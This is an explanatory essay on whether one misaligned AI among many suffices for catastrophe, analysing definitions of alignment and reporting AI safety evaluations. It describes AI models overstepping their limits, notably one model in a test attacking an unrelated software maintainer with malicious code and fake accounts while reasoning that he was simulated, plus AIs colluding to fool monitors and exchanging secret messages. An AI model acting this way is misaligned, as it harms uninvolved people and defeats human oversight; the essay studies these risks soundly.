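# How the argument that one rogue AI is enough changes when alignment is not a yes-or-no property

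## The argument that one misaligned AI is enough, and the reply that good AIs will stop it

The one-rogue-system argument is that if many powerful AI systems exist, one misaligned system among them is enough for catastrophe. The usual answer, the checking reply, is that well-behaved AI systems will detect, restrain or defeat a badly behaved one. Catastrophe here means something far worse than a serious accident. *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical analysis by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne of how humanity might survive extremely powerful AI, counts three outcomes as a failure to survive: extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It leaves out the milder case in which AI systems hold political control but people still largely run their own lives.

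### Basic vocabulary

A model is the very large set of numbers that training produces. It turns inputs, such as a request, into outputs, such as text or a command to a computer. An AI system is a model plus whatever lets it act, such as its instructions, software tools and the accounts it can reach. An instance is one running copy of a model. A company trains a model once and may then run thousands of instances at the same time, each on a different job. A principal is the person or organization whose wishes the system is meant to serve.

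Misalignment is a mismatch between a system's aims or conduct and some target that people have set for it. Some writers take the target to be the wishes of the system's principal, some take it to be human values in general, and some take it to be only human survival. A system can meet one target and miss another. For example, an AI that faithfully helps a terrorist build a weapon is aligned with its principal and badly misaligned with everybody else. A rogue system is a misaligned one that acts against people and that its principals can no longer stop.

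If a company runs ten thousand instances of one model, it is unclear whether they count as one AI or ten thousand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, address this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use "a single AI" for any amount of machinery that does not seriously compete with itself, so instances working toward the same end are parts of one AI. They do this to simplify the exposition, and they think the question is probably more semantic than substantive. That seems fair for most purposes, but the question matters more in an argument that starts from "many systems", because ten thousand instances with the same fault differ from ten thousand systems that each have a separate chance of going wrong.

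### The argument in four premises

The argument that one rogue AI is enough goes as follows. "(label)" marks each premise whose truth depends on where the line between "aligned" and "misaligned" is drawn.

1. Many powerful AI systems will exist.
2. At least one of them will be misaligned. (label)
3. A powerful misaligned system causes catastrophe unless something stops it. (label)
4. Nothing reliably stops it.

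If all four are true, catastrophe follows.

The forecast that many powerful AIs will exist is contested. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a world under one dominant AI, a "singleton", with worlds of many AIs, which may be an oligopoly, where a few AIs compete in a semi-stable balance, or "fully diluted", with an almost unlimited number of them. Under a singleton, everything depends on how its makers shaped that one system, and there are no other AIs to check it. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to predict whether one AI or several will end up dominant. One AI might use a breakthrough to shut out its competitors, or several might jointly build a successor that represents all their goals. The forecast also doesn't require each system to be smarter than people. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which millions of AIs of roughly human ability control large parts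 of the economy and of weapons systems, and they think strategic competition between those AIs and humans could end in destruction.

The claim that at least one AI will be misaligned is true if any single system is misaligned. Adding systems makes this more likely, but how much more likely depends on whether the systems fail independently.

Cappelen and colleagues give the standard reasons why a misaligned system would be so dangerous. Almost any goal takes scarce resources, and the computing hardware that AI systems run on consumes a great deal of them. Power is useful for nearly every goal, so a capable system has a reason to gather it whatever its final goal is. People will also try to keep control of the systems they build, which gives a system with different goals a reason to resist. On this account, a conflicting goal and enough ability to pursue it make a system dangerous, even if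 it has no hatred of people.

A similar argument holds that one careless developer is enough. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky (2022) imagines that researchers discover a moderately capable model planning to kill people. He argues that the discovery saves nobody if the AI company DeepMind refuses to run the system but Facebook's AI laboratory destroys the world two years later. The level of risk therefore depends on the least careful developer with a powerful enough system, however careful the others are.

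### The reply in three premises

The checking reply attacks the claim that nothing reliably stops the rogue. Its premises, numbered on from the argument's, are these:

5. Most of the systems will be aligned. (label)
6. Aligned systems will want to stop a misaligned one. (label)
7. Together they will be able to.

The last premise is unmarked because it is about ability, but "they" still refers to the aligned systems, so its truth depends on how many systems count as aligned.

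The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, contains a well-known version of the reply. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, expected progress to be gradual and to involve many groups. Some of them would build controllable systems with the right guardrails, and people would use those systems against any that went rogue: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI." He thought the police would be strong enough because breakthroughs spread fast. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which other researchers reproduced within three months, even without particularly detailed information. So no group would stay far ahead, and bad people would not have better technology than good people. LeCun also described an AI built to manipulate voters. It would first have to get past each voter's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart as the attacker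 and would filter its messages like spam.

LeCun claims less than the three premises do, which makes the position easier to defend in two ways. LeCun needs only *some* systems to be controllable, while the usual form of the reply requires *most*. LeCun's good AIs also don't need goals of their own, because people use them as tools. An obedient system is enough, provided that its principals notice the danger and give the order in time.

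Two other features of the interview make the reply harder to rely on. First, LeCun agreed that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are not controllable. His confidence rested on a different design, "objective-driven" AI, which derives its answers by optimizing a stated objective that includes guardrails. Engineers had yet to build the AIs meant to police rogue ones. Second, LeCun moved between discussing an AI that has gone rogue and an AI that a hostile government has built and that does exactly as it is told. In the second case, "good" and "bad" in "my good AI against your bad AI" describe the AIs' principals.

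### Why Yudkowsky and Soares do not trust several AIs

Yudkowsky and Soares answer such plans in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, another page of the companion to their book. They expect AIs that are smart enough to matter to collude. They compare the situation to a city of sociopaths nominally ruled by a few children. The children may benefit for a while from fights between factions, and may offer large rewards for reports of plots, but only until the sociopaths can take the treasure that funds the rewards. They also see a dilemma in using AIs as monitors, because a monitor must be clever enough to see through other AIs' tricks but not so clever that it might betray the people it works for. They expect the pressure to peak just when the monitored AIs are close to finishing a truly aligned superintelligence, since the misaligned ones will never get another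 chance at power after that. They point out that present-day AIs, even ones trained separately, can already send each other secret messages.

*AGI Ruin* describes one way such collusion could work. Suppose one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants only staples, while a second AI checks the designs and secretly wants only paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can confirm that this commitment is binding, perhaps by reasoning about the designer's code, it does better by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. The two AIs don't need a shared goal, and the designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants. Humans cannot join the bargain because they cannot reliably reason about a superintelligence's code. Yudkowsky concludes that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally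 cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if AIs settle their disputes by law, that law need not protect people. Humans do not consider a neighbour a thief for taking eggs from a hen. In the same way, AIs could consistently respect each other's property but not ours.

All of this is a strong objection to one plan, namely setting misaligned AIs against each other and hoping to benefit. Everyone in the city except the children is a sociopath, and both the staple-maker and the paperclip-maker are misaligned from the start. LeCun assumes that some of the systems really are controllable. The two sides are thus arguing about different populations. If a few capable systems would in fact side with people, the collusion argument needs a further step, to show that a rogue could buy them off or beat them. If none would, the checking reply has nobody to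 send. (Strictly, Yudkowsky and Soares do not need the one-rogue-system argument at all, since they expect every superintelligence built with present methods to be misaligned. What they add to it is support for the claim that nothing reliably stops a rogue.)

Even AIs that really are on our side might not be enough to stop a misaligned one. Cappelen and colleagues consider the proposal to use AI to make AI safer, and they expect danger and safety to grow at fluctuating rates, with neither reliably ahead. A defence that is ahead in most years could therefore still fail if a serious threat comes in a year when it is behind.

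### What speakers in recorded debates disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) traces where disagreements about existential risk begin. It uses language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast into chains of premises. The September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. DeepSeek and Claude each extracted the chains, and GPT-4.1 combined the results. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation. The researchers then compared optimistic chains about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers and looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a conflict that would remain even if the speakers first settled some other point. Claims about what causes what made up about 40% of the roots, forecasts about 26%, disputes over facts 19%, and disputes over values 11%.

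The idea that diversity and rivalry among AIs provide protection appears in only three chains, from two speakers, in their catalogue of optimistic arguments. Optimists more often argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence (ten chains, ten speakers). The most common pessimistic argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, appears in 14 chains from 12 speakers. These counts reflect what one podcast's guests chose to say, so they measure how popular an argument is, not whether it is right.

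According to the rivalry argument, advanced AIs will have diverse goals and conflicting interests, their conflict will keep any one of them from dominating, and defensive systems will be at least as smart as attacking ones. The argument relies on a balance of power rather than on good AIs policing bad ones, so no AI has to be aligned, and the difficulty of finding enough aligned systems doesn't arise. But it is vulnerable to Yudkowsky's prediction about the 20 superintelligences, because a balance among AIs protects people only if the AIs have some reason to include them.

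Truong and colleagues also compare LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who holds that nobody can control superintelligence and that a single failure could be irreversible. They trace the disagreement to three sources: whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a distributed population of good AIs can make catastrophic failures recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of threat and countermeasure holds for risks that allow no second chance. The list depends partly on the method, since the 2025 version of the study looked for only one source and found, for the same two speakers, a factual dispute about whether designers can control AI at all. Even so, in the newer analysis the reply that good AIs will stop a rogue one is a real point of disagreement between the two men, who both treat extinction as unacceptable.

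### "Aligned" and "misaligned" as shorthand

It would be unfair to call the two labels a blunder on either side. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that alignment is all-or-nothing. LeCun told Fridman that guardrails would sometimes be slightly wrong and that engineers would correct them, as they refined jet engines over decades. Cappelen and colleagues say that they make simplifying assumptions. They treat alignment (powerful AIs have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity) and oversight (people detect and disable any AIs that have such a goal) as separate ways to survive, and they estimate the chance of oversight assuming that alignment has already failed. The reply that good AIs will stop a misaligned one combines the two, because it relies on aligned systems for the oversight.

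The same paper also shows why the shorthand can mislead. It argues that survival requires no strong form of alignment and that indifference would be enough. An AI that cares only about obscure mathematics and never troubles anyone is safe in that sense, but it would do nothing to stop a rogue. If this AI counts as aligned, it becomes easier to believe that most systems are aligned, but false that aligned systems will want to stop the rogue. The argument's own premise fails if the AI counts as misaligned, because it is powerful and causes no catastrophe.

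A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman AI exists. When there are many AI systems, judging the argument requires answering more questions than these. The order of the questions matters, because nobody can estimate the chance that a system is bad enough before deciding what "bad enough" means.

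1. How should one describe a system that behaves well in some respects or situations and badly in others?
2. How often do real systems misbehave, and under what conditions?
3. How serious must a system's faults be, and with how much capability and opportunity, before it could cause catastrophe?
4. How likely is it that at least one system reaches that point, if many systems may share the same flaw?
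5. How many of the others would notice and act against it, and how many would stand aside or join in?
6. Whom would the defenders obey if their principals disagreed about what to defend?

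## Describing a system more finely than "aligned" or "misaligned"

Alignment is a relation between two things. As Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out, anyone who calls an AI aligned has to say which thing should match which target, and researchers give answers that pull against each other. The bare label leaves the answers out. It also leaves out how large a mismatch is, when it appears, and whether a system with good aims reliably acts on them. Four questions recover most of what is missing:

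1. How far does the system depart from its target?
2. In which situations does it depart?
3. Whose wishes does it serve?
4. How dependably does it act on its good aims?

Four invented systems show the difference. The flatterer is an office assistant that aims to please whoever is talking to it, so it praises a business plan with an obvious flaw. The careless worker tries to do exactly what its principal asks but skips checks, and sometimes deletes the wrong folder. The cheat does honest work on every task it can complete, but when a task is impossible it fakes the result and reports success. The loyal servant works for a blackmailer, and is skilled, careful and honest with its principal.

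### How far, and from what

A distance needs an endpoint. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, lists the main candidates, mostly for the simple case of one person and one AI. There are five kinds of target, or six if one splits preferences in two as Gabriel does:

- Instructions: the AI does what the person tells it to do. It may then be far too literal. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that had learned to maximize its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.
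- Expressed intentions: the AI does what the person means. People can mean to do something foolish or cruel.
- Revealed preferences: the AI does what the person's behaviour shows they prefer. Many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, people often choose things that hurt them, and their everyday choices say little about emergencies.
- Informed preferences: the AI does what the person would want if they were rational and well informed. A rational, well-informed person can still want to harm somebody.
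- Interests: the AI does what is objectively good for the person. Stealing might be good for them.
- Values: the AI does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this. Somebody must then choose the values, and it is unclear who has the right to.

Gabriel favours the last of these, despite the difficulty. The choice of target changes how well aligned the flatterer is, even though its conduct stays the same. It may do very well by its users' revealed preferences, because they keep coming back, but it does badly by their informed preferences, since nobody who knew about the flaw in the plan would want to hear that the plan was fine.

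Jha and colleagues group the uses of "alignment" in research into three ideals, which differ in both their target and what they apply to. Task reliability applies to measurable behaviour. Under this ideal, an AI is aligned if it does what we want, and misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent ones in at least one respect. Social judiciousness applies to AIs in the settings where people use them, and an AI fails it if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends. Takeover avoidance applies to what a very capable future AI is optimizing for, and the AI is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world.

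If "misaligned" means failing to do tasks reliably, practically every system is misaligned to some degree. The one-rogue-system argument's premise that at least one system will be misaligned then becomes trivially true. But its premise that a powerful misaligned system causes catastrophe unless something stops it becomes absurd, because it now covers a powerful system that makes arithmetic mistakes. The argument needs a single meaning of "misaligned" that makes both premises plausible.

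Departures from a target also differ in kind. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reserves "misaligned behaviour" for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI that tries to make money on the stock market and loses it through a wrong guess has done something unintended, but it is not misaligned. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing money, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation. So the careless worker, which does poorly on task reliability, is not misaligned at all in Carlsmith's sense. (Carlsmith admits to having no rigorous way of telling faulty objectives from other faults, and doubts that the line is always deep.)

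Some faulty objectives matter far more than others. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and should supply two towns, but whose objectives lead it to supply only one of them during certain storms. This may do a lot of harm, but it does not threaten humanity's future. Carlsmith worries about misaligned power-seeking, in which a system actively tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. The grid AI would be doing this if it broke into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid. A little power-seeking could be worse than a lot of favouritism between towns, so a description of a system's misalignment needs to include its kind as well as its degree.

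### In which situations

Carlsmith has two notions of alignment that differ only in the situations they cover. A little notation, which is not Carlsmith's own, makes the difference easy to see. An input is information that reaches a system through the channels its designers intended, such as a typed request. (Changing the model's internal numbers does not count as an input. A soldier's loyalty, Carlsmith remarks, need not withstand arbitrary brain surgery.) Let P be the set of all physically possible inputs, R the set of inputs the system will in fact receive, and M the set of inputs to which it responds with misaligned behaviour. Then:

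- A system is fully aligned if M and P have no member in common.
- A system is practically aligned if M and R have no member in common.

Since R is part of P, full alignment guarantees practical alignment, but not the reverse. Replacing M with the smaller set of inputs on which the system engages in misaligned power-seeking gives the definitions of full and practical "PS-alignment", where PS stands for power-seeking.

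Full PS-alignment and practical alignment do not imply each other. The grid AI might never seek power under any circumstances, which makes it fully PS-aligned, and still fail practical alignment in the first big storm. Another AI might behave perfectly on every input it ever receives, but would try to seize control of a country if it received one strange message.

The cheat is never fully aligned, but as long as nobody gives it an impossible task, it is practically aligned and has no record of cheating. It can therefore stop being practically aligned without changing. This could happen if the company that sells it finds a new kind of customer, which makes R grow. Running more instances can have the same effect, because ten thousand instances will meet more odd requests than one.

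Carlsmith says that practical alignment is what we ultimately care about, but he also calls it a red flag if a developer's system would harm people or seize power over them in some physically possible circumstances. This matters especially when there are many AIs, because the developer is not the only one who chooses R, the inputs the system actually receives. A hostile person or another AI can search for an input in M, the inputs on which the system would misbehave, and send it. Suppose that a thousand guard systems have behaved perfectly for years. That record covers only inputs they received before any AI went rogue. Once a rogue exists, R also includes whatever it sends them.

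### Whose wishes

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave an influential definition that largely leaves values aside. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what we want it to do, and misaligned if it is not. The definition is binary, and it is a little loose about whose wishes count. Within a few sentences, Christiano moves from what "you" want to what "we" want, and then to an AI at cross purposes with humanity. This looseness is harmless in conversation, but it leaves unclear how to classify the loyal servant, which tries as hard as it can to do what its principal wants and so is at cross purposes with everyone the principal blackmails.

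Carlsmith clarifies that intent alignment differs from sharing someone's values. An AI that wants as many apples as possible is intent aligned with an apple-lover only if it acts on something like a hypothesis about what the person wants, and so is ready to ask whether they would prefer oranges. Intent alignment also differs from competence, since a system can try to do what a person wants and be wrong about what that is.

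Carlsmith's definitions refer to designers' intentions, which Carlsmith acknowledges might not be good. In a footnote's example, Bob, an AI that wants only to maximize paperclips, builds Fred, another AI with the same sole goal. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as Fred keeps trying to maximize paperclips, even if in some circumstances this kills Bob.

PS-alignment does not rule out the loyal servant either. Suppose the blackmailer is also its designer and orders it to take over a ministry's computers. It gains power in a way its designer intended, so it is still PS-aligned. To count it as misaligned, we need an alignment target that covers more people than the principal. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes developers as choosing whether to consider only the user or also the preferences, goals and well-being of others. Decent principals can also want incompatible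 things, and those cases are harder than that of a wicked principal.

### How dependably

A system with good aims can still be a poor ally, for example because its help depends on a deal. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, separates two things people mean when they say that an AI is trying to do what somebody wants. The AI may share that person's values, or it may be trading with them, as a paperclip maximizer might work for a wage and spend the money on paperclips. Both satisfy Christiano's definition, and Barnett thinks that trade and law might be enough for people and AIs to live together. The difference matters for the checking reply because an AI that helps people for a wage has a reason to listen if a rogue offers more, which is how Yudkowsky's staple-maker won over a checker that cared only about paperclips. An AI that shares people's values can't be bought this way, although it might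 still be deceived.

The other reason is inconsistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure it by running the same model on the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the scatter between runs. "Error-incoherence" is the proportion of error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no consistent direction.

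To see how the measure works, imagine a guard that should report a rogue whenever it sees one. Score a report as 1 and silence as 0, and suppose the guard reports in a proportion p of runs. Its average score is 1 − p below the target, so bias² is (1 − p)². The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p). The two add up to a total error of 1 − p, which is how often the guard stays silent, and variance makes up a proportion p of that total. A guard that reports nine times in ten has an error of 0.1, nine tenths of it variance. A guard that reports one time in ten has an error of 0.9, only a tenth of it variance. The first guard means to report rogues but sometimes fails, while the second looks more like one that sides with the rogue and occasionally reports it by mistake. Judging a guard requires the total error as well as the proportion due to variance because, as Hägele and colleagues note,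 a model can make fewer errors overall while a larger share of them is incoherent.

In their tests, models failed more incoherently the longer they spent reasoning or acting. The researchers conclude that future AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The models were from 2025 and much weaker than today's best, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends. If it holds for systems powerful enough to matter, it weakens both sides of the debate, because AIs that cannot stick to a task are less dangerous as rogues and less useful as guards against them.

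### The four systems under five definitions

The table sorts the four systems. Intent alignment here means alignment with the intentions of each system's own principal. The classifications assume that none of the systems seeks power in ways its designer did not intend.

| System | Task reliability | Intent alignment | Practical alignment | Practical PS-alignment | Social judiciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
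| Flatterer | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Careless worker | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned | Depends on the job |
| Cheat | Misaligned | Aligned, except on impossible tasks | Aligned until an impossible task arrives | Aligned | Depends on what it fakes |
| Loyal servant | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned | Misaligned |

No system gets the same verdict in every column. Under practical PS-alignment, all four are aligned, so none is a rogue. Under task reliability, only the blackmailer's servant is aligned. Some cells are also open to dispute. A flatterer that honestly but wrongly believes people want flattery is intent aligned, but another flatterer could behave identically and belong in a different cell because its motive is different.

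The differences between the columns matter mainly when one side switches columns from one premise to the next. A defender of the one-rogue-system argument may count the cheat and the flatterer to show that misaligned systems are common, and then assume that a misaligned system seeks power. A defender of the checking reply may count the careless worker and the loyal servant to show that most systems are aligned, and then expect all of them to protect humanity, even though the servant will do so only if the blackmailer it serves agrees.

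Answers to the four questions are harder to misuse in this way. The careless worker has no fault in its aims and serves its principal everywhere, but it is undependable. The cheat departs seriously from its target in one kind of situation and is dependable in all others. The flatterer departs slightly from its target in almost every conversation, and very consistently. The loyal servant's only problem is that it never departs from its principal's wishes.

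### The objection to "solving" alignment

People who fear that AI agents will take control of human affairs often say that we should "solve the alignment problem". In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*, Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung (2026) argue that such talk often treats alignment as binary, as a natural kind (a category that exists whatever our purposes are, as gold does), as mainly a technical and scientific problem, as realistically achievable, or as something one can clearly operationalize (turn into a definite test). They argue that each of these assumptions may be false, and that the framing may bias society towards developing and deploying AI faster than is responsible. This might happen because, if alignment is binary, a company that announces its AI is aligned seems to have no reason left to wait.

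The four invented systems support the doubt about natural kinds, since the five definitions classify them differently. They are weaker evidence against yes-or-no definitions in general. Carlsmith's full alignment is a yes-or-no property, and it is useful because it specifies which behaviour counts and on which inputs. Any threshold gives a yes-or-no answer, and the harm comes from reporting that answer without the threshold.

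The paper does not seem to have drawn a published reply, but an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum about a similar claim suggests what one might look like. The post *why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares alignment to geopolitical stability and a happy marriage, which people maintain and renegotiate but never solve once and for all. A reader answers that an automated system generally competent at maintaining and negotiating would deserve to be called the solution. This is a fair objection to the claim that alignment cannot be solved, but it does not address the claim that alignment comes in degrees. Under the reader's own definition, such a system behaves, as far as it can while still winning, in the general best interest of "insert X", which leaves open whose interests it serves.

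Dung and Mai (2025) make a related point about safety methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They assume that any one technique may fail, so they recommend several layers of protection instead of searching for a single extremely dependable technique.

### Single scores, and labels given in hindsight

A finer description is easily lost, most commonly by averaging it into one number. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful chat and computer code with undisclosed security holes. When insecure code made up a fifth of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions. The figure was 22.3% when a standing instruction told the model to lay out its answers as Python code.

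Suppose that one request in a hundred carries an instruction like this, and that the model behaves perfectly on the rest. Its overall rate of misaligned answers is 0.01 × 22.3%, or about 0.2%. A model that misbehaves at random on 0.2% of all requests would get the same score. But the first model would fail repeatedly in every instance run by a software firm that used the instruction, while the second model's failures would be rare and scattered across users. The average hides this difference, which matters for predicting whether systems will go wrong together. Averaging over questions also hides how individual questions behave. Dubiński and colleagues found that the overall rate under the coding instruction rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rate on some questions peaked at a middling share and then fell.

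A single score also hides trade-offs between targets. Jha and colleagues give the example of training a model to state fewer falsehoods. This is progress on task reliability, and often on social judiciousness. But someone worried about takeover may object, because a model with a more accurate picture of its own situation could scheme more effectively against its overseers.

A description of a system's alignment also becomes less useful if people choose the label after seeing the outcome. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, observes that nobody can see an intention directly, so after almost any disaster someone can say the result was unintended. If this is enough to make the system misaligned, misalignment explains every failure and no test can count against that explanation. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's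 language models, in 2000. It might well have been aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, a label based on consequences would make the inventor misaligned after the fact. Großmann recommends setting the target before seeing the result and using the standard of negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known beforehand. One can accept this without accepting Großmann's larger thesis that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended use.

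Both sides of the debate about rogue AI can make this mistake. Suppose the careless worker opens the wrong valve at a chemical plant and thousands of people die. Someone who called it aligned the day before but now calls it misaligned has made the one-rogue-system argument impossible to disprove, because every disaster will be blamed on a misaligned system. A defender of the checking reply can do the same by deciding that any guard that failed to stop a rogue was never really aligned.

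Carlsmith acknowledges that fixing the target beforehand has a limit. A robot's designers may have had no intentions about how it should react to an asteroid impact, yet full alignment covers every physically possible input, including this one. Carlsmith suggests that one might then ask whether the behaviour would be unwanted. Somebody has to judge, perhaps after the event, what the designers would have said. This allows a little hindsight, but far less than deciding whether the system was misaligned from the damage it caused.

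## Finding out when and how often real systems misbehave

Nobody can list the inputs on which a model will misbehave by reading its internal numbers, so researchers have to sample its behaviour by putting it in situations and recording what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, explains in *Investigating models for misalignment* (2025) how this differs from testing capability. One success in a capability test proves that a model can do something, but one run of an alignment test shows little about what the model will do, because the same model may behave well on one attempt and badly on the next.

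A rate of misconduct is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what situation the model was in, how many runs there were, and what the researchers changed between them. To judge motive, a reader also needs to know whether the model could tell that the act was wrong, because a model that can't recognise harm has a different fault from one that recognises it and carries on.

### A test that reached real people

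In July 2026 AISI gave several models a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model had to retrieve secret data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off. In the worst run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It also created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

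How often this happened depends on what one counts. Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These came from a few connected behaviours, so they were not separate cases. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts runs instead, and reports unsanctioned action in 10 out of 122, or 8%. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, out of its 43, or 21%. That leaves one run in 79 for all the other models. The pooled 8% is therefore too low for Mythos 5 and too high for the other models as a group, and even the 21% is a rate for one exercise.

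### Replaying the incident

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", meaning invented characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, the attack looks like a factual mistake and is only weak evidence about its willingness to hurt anyone. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces a set of experiments on this question, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes them in full.

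When a model's working memory fills up during a long task, it writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. For the experiments, the researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and corrected wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was an unrelated outsider, that the connection led to the live internet, and that the attack would affect real people.

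In some runs, the researchers let the model continue its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program made up the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked the model directly whether attacking would hurt a real person and whether the attack was within the exercise's limits. They ran 25 continuations with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on in steps of two up to 16, for a total of 225 per model. Only the information in the summary changed, so any large difference in conduct should come from that information.

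With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but its conduct did not change. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. A run counted as continuing if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful act against the maintainer. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the model attacked in only three of 25 runs.

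Those samples are small, and a model with a true attack rate anywhere between about 3% and 31% could plausibly produce three attacks in 25 runs. Still, the fall from 25 to three is far too large to be luck, and it gives some evidence about motive. Telling Mythos 5 that it would hurt a stranger made no visible difference, but telling it to stop usually worked. The system looks more like an employee who cares too much about finishing the job than one who wants to do damage. It also protects outsiders only if somebody thinks to forbid the attack in advance.

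The gap between answers and conduct is between different copies, because some runs answered questions and others attacked. The researchers did not observe any single copy judge the attack wrong and then carry it out. The experiment does show that the summary contained enough information to recognize the harm, and that Mythos 5 could recognize it when asked. The attacking copies may never have considered it. Across the models in this experiment, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

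When Mythos 5 did discuss the maintainer, its arguments tended to favour the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and every invalid argument they found supported that conclusion. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that no proper exercise would authorise an attack on a stranger, so this person could not be a stranger. But this assumes the attack was authorised. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

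The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task. A further experiment supports them. As its attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. But Claude Opus 5, which graded the transcripts, judged that in 18 of 25 runs the evidence Mythos 5 had encountered pointed towards the maintainer being real.

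Mythos 5 was the worst case, but in the main comparison six of seven models frequently continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would hurt real people. The exception, Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether anybody would come to harm, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

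### Comparing newer models

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI also built 100 invented cybersecurity exercises. Each specified a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, as a share of runs, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not try. The Opus and Mythos models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

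| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
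| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 usually didn't attack because it considered the attack wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 usually didn't because the attack looked too difficult. GPT-5.5 might therefore score above zero if the target were easier or the model more skilled. Opus 4.8's score is probably too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it ran out of working memory before the test ended.

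An observed rate of zero also has a margin of error. If Opus 5.5's 300 runs had been independent, they would rule out a true rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. But they were 100 exercises run three times each, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that, and it doesn't cover other kinds of exercises.

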